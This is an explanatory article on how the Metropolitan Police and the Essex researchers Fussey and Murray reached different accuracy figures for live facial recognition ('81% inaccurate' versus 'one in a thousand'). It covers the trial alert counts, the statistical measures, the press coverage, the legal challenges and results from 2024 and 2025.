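# The Metropolitan Police and Pete Fussey's dispute over facial recognition accuracy figures

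## The London trials and what Fussey and Murray counted

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. London's main police force, the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), tried it in ten live operations between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey, a criminologist at the University of Essex, watched the last six. In July 2019 he and Daragh Murray, a specialist in human rights law at the same university, published their findings as the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The system had raised 42 alerts that they could analyse, and they could verify 8 of them as correct. Newspapers reported this as "81% inaccurate", while the Met said that in the same trials its system wrongly flagged about one face in a thousand.

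### From camera to street stop

Every deployment needs a watchlist, a set of facial images of people the police are looking for, which officers load for that operation. In the London trials, officers compiled watchlists largely by hand. They picked names from the Met's database of wanted people, which held no photographs, then searched other databases for a custody picture and details of the offence. Sometimes they had to take a screenshot, crop it and export it. The process was so slow that officers could not in practice keep the lists up to date, which led to some awkward stops.

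Police set up cameras, typically two, on a van or on poles, and stream the pictures to the software. The software finds each face and takes measurements such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the jawline, as the College of Policing explains in *Live facial recognition*. It turns these into a digital signature, compares that with the watchlist images and produces a similarity score between 0 and 1. A score that reaches a set threshold triggers an alert. The Met used the manufacturer's recommended threshold, 0.55, in all six trials Fussey watched. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist. According to Met documents, the system immediately discarded signatures that matched nobody and kept those behind an alert for 30 days.

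An alert shows an officer two pictures, the face from the camera and the face from the watchlist. In the London trials, the officer usually sat in a control room inside the van and had to decide, on the balance of probability, whether both showed the same person, a step called adjudication. An officer who finds the alert credible radios a description to colleagues on the street, who stop the person and ask for identification or, failing that, scan a fingerprint. Human review also serves a legal purpose, because the Data Protection Act 2018 generally forbids the police to take a significant decision about someone by automated processing alone. But the officer's adjudication is only an opinion about two photographs, and it takes the identity check to settle whether the software was right.

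### Ten deployments, six of them observed

These were real police operations that led to arrests, so Fussey and Murray preferred the term "test deployment" to "trial". The Met also loaded a separate "blue list" of police officers, technical staff and others involved, to monitor how well the system performed. The figures below cover only the operational watchlists of people the police wanted to find.

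| Deployment | Date | Watchlist size | Alerts | Fussey present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival | 28–29 August 2016 | 266 | 1 | No |
| Notting Hill Carnival | 27–28 August 2017 | 528 | 96 | No |
| Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall | 12 November 2017 | 42 | 7 | No |
| Port of Hull docks | 13–14 June 2018 | 144 | 0 | No |
| Stratford (Westfield) | 28 June 2018 | 489 | 5 | Yes |
| Stratford (Westfield) | 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 | Yes |
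| Soho | 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | Yes |
| Soho | 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | Yes |
| Romford | 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 | Yes |
| Romford | 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 | Yes |

The deployments produced 150 alerts in total, 46 of them in the six that Fussey observed. Hull was the only location outside London, and the Met was helping Humberside Police there. The 96 alerts at the 2017 carnival came from an earlier and apparently less accurate algorithm, so they are a poor comparison with the later results.

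During the trials, some of the Met's planners argued for lengthening the watchlist because a longer one would bring more alerts. The table shows little evidence for this. The first Stratford deployment, the shortest of the six, produced as many alerts with a watchlist of 489 images as the first day in Soho did with 2,226. The second Stratford deployment ran for ten hours and produced one alert. Crowd density and the hours the cameras ran also affect the number of alerts, and Fussey and Murray concluded that the raw number is a poor measure of how well the system works.

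### Who did the research and who paid for it

Fussey observed the trials. He watched officers argue over alerts in the control rooms, talked to the teams on the street, and attended briefings, debriefings and planning meetings. Murray led the legal analysis, reviewing the Met's documents and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights.

The Met paid for the deployments, but the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder of social science, paid for the study through a University of Essex project on human rights and big data. Much of the press wrongly reported that the Met had commissioned the report, including the Independent (Forrest, 2019, *Police urged to axe facial recognition*) and ABC News (Davies, 2019, *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police were innocent*). In the trade press, Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system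 inaccurate in four out of five cases*, described the Met as attacking "a report it commissioned". The mistake is understandable because the Met did invite the two academics to report on the last six deployments, as Fussey and Murray later wrote in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, and it gave them generous access.

The Met's technical evaluators were working on a separate report at the same time, and the two teams agreed in advance to use the same statistics. Fussey and Murray checked every stop against the evaluators' records, so both teams worked from one list of alerts. They also adopted the evaluators' counting rules, under which a person who sets off two alerts at about the same moment counts once. They warned that the two teams might still draw different inferences from these facts. They sent the Met a draft so it could correct factual errors and reply,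 but the Met chose not to reply.

### The count

Fussey and Murray excluded four of the 46 alerts, leaving 42. Three went off before the street teams were in place, one at the first Stratford deployment and one on each day in Romford, so nobody could have acted on them. The fourth was for a person in Romford whom officers had already stopped that afternoon after an earlier alert.

Officers rejected 16 of the 42 as not credible and let the people walk on. In the remaining 26 cases they tried to stop the person. Four of these people got away, mostly by vanishing into a crowd, and officers checked the identity of the other 22. Fourteen turned out to be somebody else, and Fussey and Murray call these verified incorrect matches. Eight really were the person on the watchlist, which makes them verified correct matches. The alert-by-alert records break down like this:

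| Deployment | Eligible alerts | Judged not credible | Not found | Checked and wrong | Checked and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, February | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **42** | **16** | **4** | **14** | **8** |

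One can get several percentages out of this table, and they mean quite different things.

Identity checks confirmed 8 of the 42 alerts, so at least 19.05% were correct. Of the other 34, 14 were known errors, officers rejected 16 on sight, and nobody could follow up the remaining 4. The error rate is 81% only if all 34 were mistakes.

Of the 22 people whom officers stopped and checked because of an alert, 14 (63.64%) were not the person sought. This is the firmest number in the count because every case in it ended with an identity check, and it is probably the one that matters most to people who are asked for identification. It measures the software and the officers together, because officers had already dismissed the alerts they did not believe.

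For comparison, Fussey and Murray calculated that 16 of the 42 alerts, or 38.1%, were false positives under the definition used in a Cardiff University evaluation of trials by South Wales Police. That definition counts an alert as a false positive only if the human operators judge it to be wrong. The figure is a poor guide to how often the software erred, because it leaves out all 14 people whom officers in London stopped by mistake after believing the alerts.

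A correct match did not always mean that the stop served its purpose. Seven of the eight correct matches led to an arrest, but in one of those the person said the courts had already dealt with the watchlist offence, and officers arrested them over a lesser matter, malicious communications. The eighth person was no longer wanted for anything, and officers took no action. In one Soho case, the system picked the wrong person, who happened to be wanted for something else.

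In Soho and Romford, none of the nine verified incorrect matches had a similarity score above 0.60, while six of the eight correct ones did. A threshold of 0.61 would have spared all nine of those people a stop, but it would also have missed two people who were on the list. The numbers are too small for this to be more than a hint, but the results do depend on the threshold setting as well as the software.

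### What the authors declined to claim

Fussey and Murray qualified their figures more carefully than most of the people who quoted them. They avoided the term "false positive" in their headline count because people define it in competing ways. Some divide false alerts by the number of alerts, and others by the number of faces the cameras scanned, which gives a far smaller figure. They said that settling who was right, or supplying an agreed method for measuring accuracy, was beyond the scope of their report. They added in a note that the system was *verifiably* correct eight times, and that readers should not take this to mean it was correct only eight times. The university later dropped this qualifier on its page *Who's watching you?*, which describes LFR as "only correct in 19% of cases".

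The true number of correct alerts is likely to be close to eight, though it could be a little higher. The total would reach 28 of 42 only if all 20 unchecked alerts were right. Fussey and Murray thought it might be reasonable to assume that the 16 rejected alerts were errors, and two of them plainly were, since the computer had paired a face with someone of the wrong gender. Officers also decided later that two of the four people who got away were not the people sought.

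It could be higher because officers sometimes rejected correct alerts. On the second day in Soho, one officer decided that the two faces in an alert were too far apart in age. A colleague had meanwhile left the van and stopped the person, who turned out to be wanted. In Romford in February, the control room dismissed another alert, but a street team with a handheld device stopped the person anyway, and that match was also correct. Two of the eight verified correct matches would therefore have been among the rejected alerts if other officers had not made the stops.

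### How far officers could tell a good alert from a bad one

Most of the errors were incorrect alerts that officers judged credible. Fussey and Murray called human judgment of the alerts "extremely unreliable", noting that officers had found 26 of them credible and only eight were correct. The control room had rejected at least four of those 26, but street teams with handheld devices pursued them anyway. Excluding these leaves 7 correct matches in 18 checked stops, which is hardly better.

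Officers seem to have trusted the system at first. At a briefing on 28 June 2018, one told colleagues it was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", but all four alerts that officers followed up that day were wrong. Officers accepted the first seven eligible alerts, six of which were wrong, and first overruled the system midway through the third deployment. After that they rejected alerts fairly often. Their screening helped somewhat, since 36% of the people they checked were correctly identified, whereas only 19% of all alerts were correct.

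Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene", as they called it. Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still deciding, and every time an attempted stop followed. When those in the van disagreed, the policy in Romford was to intervene. The handheld devices made the problem worse because they displayed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold and let street teams act before the control room had decided. In one such stop, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that he was not the person on the watchlist.

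### The report's main subject

Accuracy takes up a fairly small part of the report. Fussey and Murray were mainly concerned with whether the Met was entitled to run the deployments as it did. No statute explicitly authorised LFR, and they thought the implicit authority the Met claimed, chiefly from the common law, was probably too vague to meet the human rights requirement that an interference with privacy be "in accordance with the law". They found no proper assessment of whether the technology was necessary or whether something less intrusive would do, and they judged it "highly possible" that a court would hold the trials unlawful. The criteria for the watchlists were unclear, with "wanted" covering both people sought by the courts and people the police merely wished to question. The Met had also mixed research with policing, so avoiding the cameras could be seen as either declining to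 take part in an experiment or behaving suspiciously, and officers did stop people for it. In the University of Essex's statement *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition technology* (2019), Fussey and Murray called for all live trials to cease until the police had addressed these concerns and there had been a proper national debate. The Met nevertheless moved to regular operational use in early 2020.

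## The 2019 headlines and the Met's rejection of the report

The University of Essex announced the report on 3 July 2019 in a statement about law and procedure. Sky News and the Guardian had the story as an exclusive. The Guardian's *Police face calls to end use of facial recognition software* reported in its first sentence that matches were "only correct in a fifth of cases" and that the system probably broke human rights law. Sky's headline said that 81% of the "suspects" flagged by the Met's technology were innocent, a figure that was repeated much more widely than the legal argument.

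### From eight verified matches to "81% innocent"

Getting from the report to Sky's headline takes two steps. The first is to drop the word "verifiably" and count every alert except the eight as an error. The second is to treat everyone wrongly flagged as innocent. Sky's story took both steps, judging by the passage that the technology news site Slashdot reproduced in *81% of 'Suspects' Flagged By Met's Police Facial Recognition Technology Innocent*. Sky told readers that four out of five people identified as possible suspects "are innocent", and explained "81% inaccurate" as meaning that, in the vast majority of cases, the system had flagged faces "when they were not on a wanted list".

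Identity checks confirmed a wrong match for only 14 people. Most of the 20 unchecked alerts were probably wrong too, so "81% inaccurate" is a reasonable estimate of the share of false alerts, though the headlines left out the caveat. "81% innocent" is harder to defend because it makes a claim about people whom nobody identified. Identity checks also do not test innocence, and one person wrongly matched in Soho was wanted for something else.

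Other outlets distorted the finding in different ways. Davies, for ABC News, repeated that 81% of flagged suspects were innocent. Thompson wrote that the system "regularly misidentified people who were then wrongly stopped", which could lead readers to think there were 34 wrongful stops, when the report recorded 14. In Forbes, Brewster (2019) wrote in *London Police Facial Recognition 'Fails 80% Of The Time'* that the trial had "failed to work 80% of the time". This claim is the furthest from the report, because the cameras ran for hours between alerts and Fussey and Murray could not know how often the system failed to spot a wanted person.

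Computer Weekly came closest, reporting that the researchers were "absolutely confident about only eight of those matches". The doubt about the other alerts came from the missing identity checks, but the article blamed it on unclear watchlist criteria, which were a separate problem.

### The Met's reply

The Met had given its own account of the trials a few weeks earlier, in May 2019, when the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises the Mayor, reported on them. In a statement that a London community newspaper printed as *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019), the force stressed that the watchlists in the final trials held only people wanted for violence-related offences. It also cited a number of arrests and the leaflets and posters officers had used to tell the public about the cameras.

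Deputy Assistant Commissioner Duncan Ball responded for the Met after the Essex report was published. He called the report negative and unbalanced, and said the pilot had a legal basis and had found wanted offenders. The force put its error rate at 0.1% of the faces scanned.

At that point the Met had not shared the method behind its figure, and Fussey and Murray knew about it only second-hand. They wrote that the Met's evaluators had "reportedly developed a methodology" that accounted for factors such as crowd density and the hours the cameras ran.

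Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, which was already taking the Met to court, accused the police of "attempting to spin stats to conceal overwhelming inaccuracy rates" (Big Brother Watch, *Sky News & others*, 2019). The accusation is only half fair, because the Met did not invent its measure in July 2019 to deflect criticism. People who evaluate the technology had already argued for dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned, in response to Big Brother Watch's 2018 claim that 98% of police facial recognition matches nationally were false. But the Met was asking the public to accept a percentage without showing the calculation, so people who wanted to check it could not.

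The press also reported the Met's figure misleadingly. Sky wrote that the force maintained its technology "only makes a mistake in one in 1,000 cases". Few readers would guess that a "case" here is a face passing the camera. The 0.1% figure also covers only one kind of mistake, and leaves out wanted people who walk past unnoticed.

Neither side disputed the eight correct matches. Big Brother Watch (2023) later tabulated the Met's results for each deployment. For the six that Fussey watched, the results add up to eight true alerts and 38 false ones, a total that includes the four alerts the Essex count excluded. The tally has no category for alerts that nobody could verify, so it counts even the people who got away as false alerts. On this point, the Met's results make the system look less accurate than the Essex report did.

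### Seventy per cent and one in a thousand

In January 2020, the Met announced that it would start using LFR operationally and offered a second accuracy figure. Assistant Commissioner Nick Ephgrave, senior Met technologist Johanna Morley, Commander McEwen and others made the force's case that month and the next. They said the system recognised 70% of the wanted people who passed the cameras and that only one passer-by in a thousand set off a false alert.

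Both of these figures came from the trials, but Police Professional's *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition* attributed them to "improvements in the technology", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the system had improved since the Essex researchers finished their work. The 70% also does not replace the 19% of alerts that Fussey and Murray could verify as correct, because it is calculated from the people on the list rather than from the alerts.

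Fussey stood by his findings. He said he did not know how the Met had reached 70%, even though he had watched the system from the control room during six deployments.

Critics had not become any more careful with their numbers in the meantime. DIGIT, a technology news site, wrote that the technology was "in fact 81% inaccurate", and Carlo gave Sky News the same figure. When the Met began operations in Stratford in February, her organisation, Big Brother Watch, published *First 'operational' use of facial recognition surveillance in Stratford, London* (2020), which described officers waiting for alerts that were "93% likely to be incorrect".

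The 93% matches the total for all ten trial deployments. The choice of deployments matters a good deal:

| Alerts counted | False or unconfirmed | All alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten deployments | 140 | 150 | 93% |
| All except Notting Hill Carnival 2017 | 45 | 54 | 83% |
| The six deployments Fussey watched | 38 | 46 | 83% |
| The alerts Fussey and Murray analysed | 34 | 42 | 81% |

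The 2017 carnival weekend, when the older algorithm produced 95 false alerts, accounts for the whole difference. The 93% figure was too high as a forecast for Stratford in 2020, and campaigners could have made their point nearly as well with about 83%. The system produced no alerts on the day.

### How the Met measured its system

The Met and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, gave the explanation Fussey lacked in their evaluation of the trials, published in 2020. Yeung and Li (2025), who compare police trials in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice in *From wild west to responsible AI testing in the wild*, write that the Met commissioned the laboratory's work.

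The evaluators needed to know how many people on the watchlist the system missed. They couldn't measure this in an ordinary deployment, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked down the street that day. So they had the police staff and volunteers on the blue list walk past the cameras among the shoppers, and compared the number of passes with the number of alerts. If the people on the blue list make 100 passes and the system recognises them on 70, its true recognition rate is 70%.

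The police later made this standard practice. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), national guidance for forces that use LFR, gives the true recognition rate the same definition and adds that a force can obtain it only by "seeding" known people in this way.

For the false alert rate, the evaluators instead divided the number of people the system wrongly matched to the operational watchlist by the number who passed through the zone where the cameras could pick up a face. The evaluation gives the number of these "recognition opportunities" at each trial in round figures, so they look like estimates.

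Two of them appear in *Face Recognition* (2024), a paper that proposes a test for when police use of the technology is proportionate. In Stratford on 28 June 2018 the cameras picked up about 10,000 people in six hours. In Romford on 14 February 2019 they picked up about 10,100 in six and three-quarter hours. Combined with the false alerts in the Big Brother Watch table, these give:

| Deployment | People passing | False alerts | False alert rate |
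|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| Romford, February 2019 | 10,100 | 13 | 0.13% (1 in 777) |
| Both | 20,100 | 18 | 0.09% (1 in 1,117) |

So the Met's "one in a thousand" is roughly right as an average, although Romford was somewhat worse than that. The Romford watchlist was four times as long as the one in Stratford, which gave each passing face more chances to resemble somebody. (The paper mistakenly gives 13 as the number of "positive matches" in Romford. There were 16 alerts, of which 13 were false.)

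The Met puts the number of faces scanned in the ten trials at about 180,000, so 140 false alerts give a rate of 0.08%. Yeung and Li write that the trials scanned about 18,260 faces, which would make the rate nearly 0.8%, eight times what the Met claimed. Their figure probably has a misplaced decimal point, because the two deployments in the table together exceed that total.

The 70% is the less reliable of the two figures. The evaluators measured it on colleagues and volunteers, but the Met presented it as the share of wanted people the system would recognise. The figure applies to both groups only if they have equally good photographs on file and behave alike in front of a camera. Officers had to use whatever custody pictures they could find of the wanted people, and a person avoiding arrest has reasons to hide their face, so the true rate for wanted people may well be lower.

 

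Yeung and Li go further and argue that the London trials could not measure missed people at all, because the police were looking for real suspects. That is true of the suspects, but Yeung and Li overlook the blue list, which existed to measure misses. Their comparison with Berlin is more useful. The German police tested their software at Südkreuz station from August 2017 on volunteers only, 312 of them in the first phase. Each carried a transmitter, so the testers knew when a volunteer had passed and whether the system had recognised them, and no officer had to stop anybody. Fussey and Murray had also mentioned Berlin, but could not tell whether the Met had ever considered doing the same.

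### What the Met argued and what it asserted

The evaluation finally gave the Met a public argument for its error rate. Its choice of measure is debatable, but readers can inspect the method, and the arithmetic is roughly right. The rest of Ball's reply held up less consistently.

He gave no support for his claim of a legal basis in July 2019. The claim gained some support that September, when the High Court ruled in the campaigner Edward Bridges's case against South Wales Police that the common law gave the police enough power to use LFR. The Met relied on this ruling in early 2020, when its *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, a document the law requires for risky uses of personal data, quoted the judges' phrase "amply sufficient". Later in 2020 the Court of Appeal found the South Wales deployments unlawful, partly because the legal framework left too much unclear, which was much the same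 complaint Fussey and Murray had made about London.

The claim that the trials found wanted offenders is true, but the numbers were small. The system correctly identified ten people on its watchlists, and eight arrests followed, according to Met figures in a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The evaluation reported nine arrests. Software and equipment had cost £240,000, but the Met had no record of staff costs, so nobody can calculate the cost per arrest.

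The evaluators attributed most of the arrests to longer watchlists, with some justification. All eight correct matches that Fussey and Murray verified came from the four deployments with about 2,000 or more people on the list, and none came from the two in Stratford, which used far shorter lists. Fussey and Murray were right that longer lists did not reliably produce more alerts, but they seem to have produced more correct ones. Soho and Romford also differed from Stratford in other ways, so list length may not fully explain the difference.

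The Met's larger claim was that LFR works better than what officers already do. Its impact assessment argued that no officer can memorise thousands of faces or easily pick one out of a crowd, and that software alerts save officers from watching camera feeds. This is plausible, but the trials did not test it, because they did not compare LFR with the same number of officers looking for the same people by ordinary means. The evaluation nevertheless concluded that LFR would help the Met "stop dangerous people and make London safer". Yeung and Li, quoted in Computer Weekly, objected that it offered no concrete evidence for this conclusion.

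The Met also cited a survey for the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, in which 58% of respondents thought it acceptable for the police to stop them because of a mistaken match, and 30% did not. Unlike the 0.1% figure, this argument concerned the people whom false alerts affect, but the respondents were judging a hypothetical stop.

The Met called the report negative and unbalanced, but it never gave the authors any feedback on the findings, despite having the draft before publication.

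## Why the two figures differ and what each one shows

The Met and its critics roughly agreed on how many false alerts there were. Their percentages differ because the Met divided that number by the number of people who walked past the cameras, while the newspapers divided it by the number of alerts. The Met's evaluators used the blue list to measure a third quantity, which connects the two percentages.

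- False alert rate = false alerts ÷ people passing the cameras
- False share of alerts = false alerts ÷ all alerts
- True recognition rate = correctly flagged passes by people on the watchlist ÷ all passes by people on the watchlist

Testers normally calculate the false alert rate using only passers-by who are not on the watchlist, as the National Physical Laboratory did in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of a rival product. Leaving out people on the watchlist hardly changes the rate, because they make up so few of the passers-by.

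### From one in a thousand to four in five

Suppose a fraction p of the people passing are on the watchlist. Let f be the false alert rate among everyone else, and t the true recognition rate. The average passer-by then produces f(1 − p) false alerts and tp correct ones, so:

false share = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + tp)

The Met's own figures are a false alert rate (f) of 0.1% and a recognition rate (t) of 70%. If 30,000 people pass the cameras and one in 3,000 is on the watchlist, the system recognises 7 of the 10 listed people, and about 30 of the other 29,990 set off false alerts. Officers get about 37 alerts, 81% of them false.

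If one in every 1,000 people in the crowd were listed, the same software would recognise 21 of the 30 listed people and still produce about 30 false alerts. The share of alerts that are false would drop to 59%. At one in 100, it would be about 12%. The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where even a good test can produce mostly false alarms.

The trials seem to have been close to the one-in-3,000 case. By the Met's count, the six deployments Fussey watched produced 38 false alerts and 8 correct ones. At a false alert rate of one in a thousand, 38 false alerts would mean about 38,000 passers-by. At a 70% recognition rate, 8 correct alerts would mean that people on the list walked past about 11 times, or about once in every 3,300 passers-by. These estimates are worked back from rounded figures, but they show that 0.1% and 81% can both be true of the same trials.

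One of the Met's first operational deployments, at Oxford Circus on 27 February 2020, shows the same contrast in real counts. According to Big Brother Watch, the system scanned 8,600 faces and raised seven false alerts and one correct one. The false alert rate was 0.08% and the false share was 87.5%. The College of Policing later advised forces that the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. The Oxford Circus deployment would have met that standard even though seven of its eight alerts were wrong, because the guidance sets no comparable limit on the false share.

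### What to divide by

The Met's measure shows how likely the system is to flag an ordinary passer-by by mistake. It also describes the software's performance regardless of who happens to walk past. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. The share of alerts that were false was therefore 100%, although the software had wrongly flagged only one person in over 330,000. Testers use the false alert rate because they want a figure that does not change this much with the crowd.

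Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's LFR work, makes a related argument in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. She says the "real plus point" is that everyone else can "go peacefully on their way".

An officer who has just received an alert and must decide whether to stop somebody needs to know how often alerts are right. The officer can work this out from the share of alerts that are false, but not from the rate per passer-by. The false share also reflects whether the operation found anyone. Big Brother Watch imagines a deployment that scans 100,000 people and raises 17 false alerts and no correct ones. Its false alert rate would be only 0.017%, even though it found no one.

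Scanning more people does not in itself improve the Met's figure, because false alerts rise in proportion. But a small percentage can still mean a large number of people. At a rate of 0.1%, scanning three million faces would produce 3,000 false alerts.

The false share seems the more useful figure for the 2019 argument, because the Met was defending real stops in an operation meant to find wanted people, and fewer than one alert in five was verifiably correct. But "81% inaccurate" is wrong as a description of the software, since the false share would have been 59% if the same software had scanned a crowd with about three times as many wanted people.

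Neither measure counts the wanted people whom the system misses. A force could set the threshold so high that the system flagged only near-certain matches. Both figures would then look excellent, even though the system missed most of the people on the watchlist who walked past. Only the true recognition rate would show this.

### The alerts nobody checked

The false share in the trials also depends on what one assumes about the 20 alerts that never led to an identity check.

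| Alerts counted as false | Number of 42 | False share |
|---|---|---|
| Errors proven by an identity check | 14 | 33% |
| Also the 16 that officers rejected | 30 | 71% |
| Also the two lost people whom officers later ruled out | 32 | 76% |
| Also the other two lost people | 34 | 81% |

The share of alerts that were wrong is much more likely to be between 71% and 81% than 33%. The 33% figure is a poor estimate because it treats all 20 unchecked alerts as correct, even the obvious mismatches. A defender of the system can say that only 14 errors were proven, and that officers may have been wrong to reject some of the other alerts.

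The same doubt applies to the Met's figure, because false alerts are the numerator in both fractions. Counting only the 14 proven errors would lower the false alert rate to about 0.04%, but the Met did not calculate it that way.

### How much 42 alerts can show

With only 42 alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the 81% figure would run from about 67% to 90% if the alerts were a random sample. For the 64% of identity checks that found the wrong person, it would run from about 43% to 80%. The real uncertainty is larger because the alerts came from only six days at three locations, with different watchlists and, in Romford, newer cameras. The data are too imprecise to justify reporting percentages to two decimal places, such as 63.64%.

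This is a fair objection to treating 81% as a fixed property of the system, but even at the bottom of the range, two in three alerts would be false.

The Met's figure is almost as uncertain, even though it is based on thousands of faces. The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of false alerts, and 38 among 38,000 people are compatible with a true rate of about 0.07% to 0.14%.

The Met has since used the small-sample argument itself. Eight of the ten people its system wrongly flagged in a year were Black, and the Met called this "a very small sample size", according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). The caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to the very low false alert rate the Met calculated from the same ten people.

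### The software or the whole operation

Someone choosing between products needs to know how the software performs on its own. The National Physical Laboratory therefore leaves operators' decisions out of its evaluation. Otherwise the software could look better or worse than it is, depending on how careful the officers were.

A member of the public has more reason to care about the whole operation, since they would not notice a false alert that an officer dismissed. Counting only the people officers checked by mistake improves the Met's result on its own measure. There were 14 in the trials, or about one in 2,700 passers-by if 38,000 went past. The result on the other measure improves much less, because those 14 were still most of the 22 people checked.

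Human review also protects people only if officers act on their doubts. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey, describe how the system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on bail, near London Bridge in February 2024. Officers correctly doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

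### Nearly seven years of alerts in one percentage

In May 2023, Big Brother Watch added up the Met's alerts since 2016 and reported that 150 of 175 were false, or about 86%. (The accompanying table contains 27 correct alerts rather than 25, which gives the 84.7% that the group also quotes.)

The total is a fair record of the whole period, but it was a poor guide to the system in use when the campaigners published their 86%. The ten trials produced 140 of the false alerts, 95 of them at the 2017 carnival. Another seven came from Oxford Circus in February 2020. In the ten deployments from January 2022 to early May 2023, the table shows only 3 false alerts out of 19, or 16%. The numbers are very small, but the share of alerts that were false had probably fallen a long way before the campaigners published their figure.

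### Both measures applied to 2024 and 2025

In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. That is a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

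The announcement does not give the total number of alerts, which is needed to calculate the exact share that were false. But if each arrest followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most 1.03% of them were false.

The actual share of false alerts was probably about half that, because many correct alerts do not lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) complained that most of the people flagged that year were not wanted for arrest. If so, there were more than 1,900 alerts in total, and about 0.5% of them were false.

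Figures for the calendar year 2025 show a similar pattern. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, counts 1,130 arrests and 925 people whom police stopped but took no further action against. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts for the same year, which is equivalent to 0.6% of Garbett's combined total of roughly 2,055.

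| Operation | Faces | False alerts | Correct alerts | False alert rate | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, 27 February 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | 1 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | About 1,900 (estimate) | 0.0003% | About 0.5% |
| British Transport Police pilot | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The Met and the British Transport Police had almost the same false alert rate, but the share of alerts that were false was high for one force and low for the other. The Met's recent results are good on both measures, so its critics can no longer use the 2019 figure to describe the current system.

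### Why the false share fell

Of the possible causes, better software and a higher threshold reduce f in the formula, and choosing places where wanted people are likely to pass raises p.

Most of the change came from f, the false alert rate, which fell about 300-fold between the trials and 2024–25. Correct alerts became only about three times as common, rising from roughly one in 4,750 passers-by to one in 1,600. If f had stayed at 0.1%, three million faces would have produced 3,000 false alerts and about 1,900 correct ones, so about 61% of alerts would still have been false.

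Software explains a good part of the difference. Computer Weekly, citing the National Physical Laboratory, reports that earlier versions of NeoFace, the Met's software, wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000 with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. The newer version wrongly flagged one in 6,000 with 10,000 images. Each passing face is compared with every image on the list, so the old software made one error in every two to four million comparisons and the new one made one in 60 million, which is 15 to 30 times fewer.

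Some of the gain came from a higher threshold. The newer test result applies at 0.60, whereas the Met used 0.55 in the trials, and the laboratory found that false alerts increased at 0.58 and 0.56. The Met's 2025 announcement does not include a true recognition rate, so it does not show how many more people the system missed at the higher threshold.

Larger watchlists are a much less likely explanation. The National Physical Laboratory treats the false alert rate as proportional to the size of the list, provided the rate is small. In its test of the rival product, the rate rose from one in 57,000 with 1,800 images to one in 5,700 with 18,000. Doubling the list therefore doubles the false alerts, and it also doubles the correct ones if the people added are as likely to walk past as those already listed. The 30 false and 7 correct alerts in the worked example become 60 and 14, and the false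 share is still 81%.

Adding people to the watchlist who live elsewhere raises the share of alerts that are false. Garbett suspects that the Met keeps adding names to a base list, and compares the result to a fishing trawler. At one deployment in July 2024, the watchlist had nearly 50 faces for every face the cameras scanned.

The choice of sites probably helped a little. The Met's September 2024 policy limits LFR to hotspots, certain security operations and places where specific intelligence suggests a listed person will be. Holgate and Farbey explain that the Met divides London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. A hexagon counts as a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Such places may well attract more wanted people, but better siting can explain at most the threefold rise in correct alerts, to which the software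 and the longer lists also contributed.

These causes don't explain the whole difference. At a rate of one false alert per 6,000 faces, the Met should have expected about 500 from three million faces, and more with a watchlist above 10,000, but it reported ten. A threshold above 0.60 could explain much of the rest. Laboratory rates are also rough, since they too depend on a few errors. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the rival product, three of the 401 volunteers set off a false alert at a threshold of 55 on that product's scale, even with a watchlist of 180,000 images.

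### Which alerts count as correct

The figures may also differ because the Met's records miss some errors. Big Brother Watch says its observers saw people trigger alerts and walk on without being stopped, and that the Met sometimes recorded these matches as correct without further checks. In the trials, the Met counted unverified alerts as false, so part of the improvement could come from a change in how it counts them.

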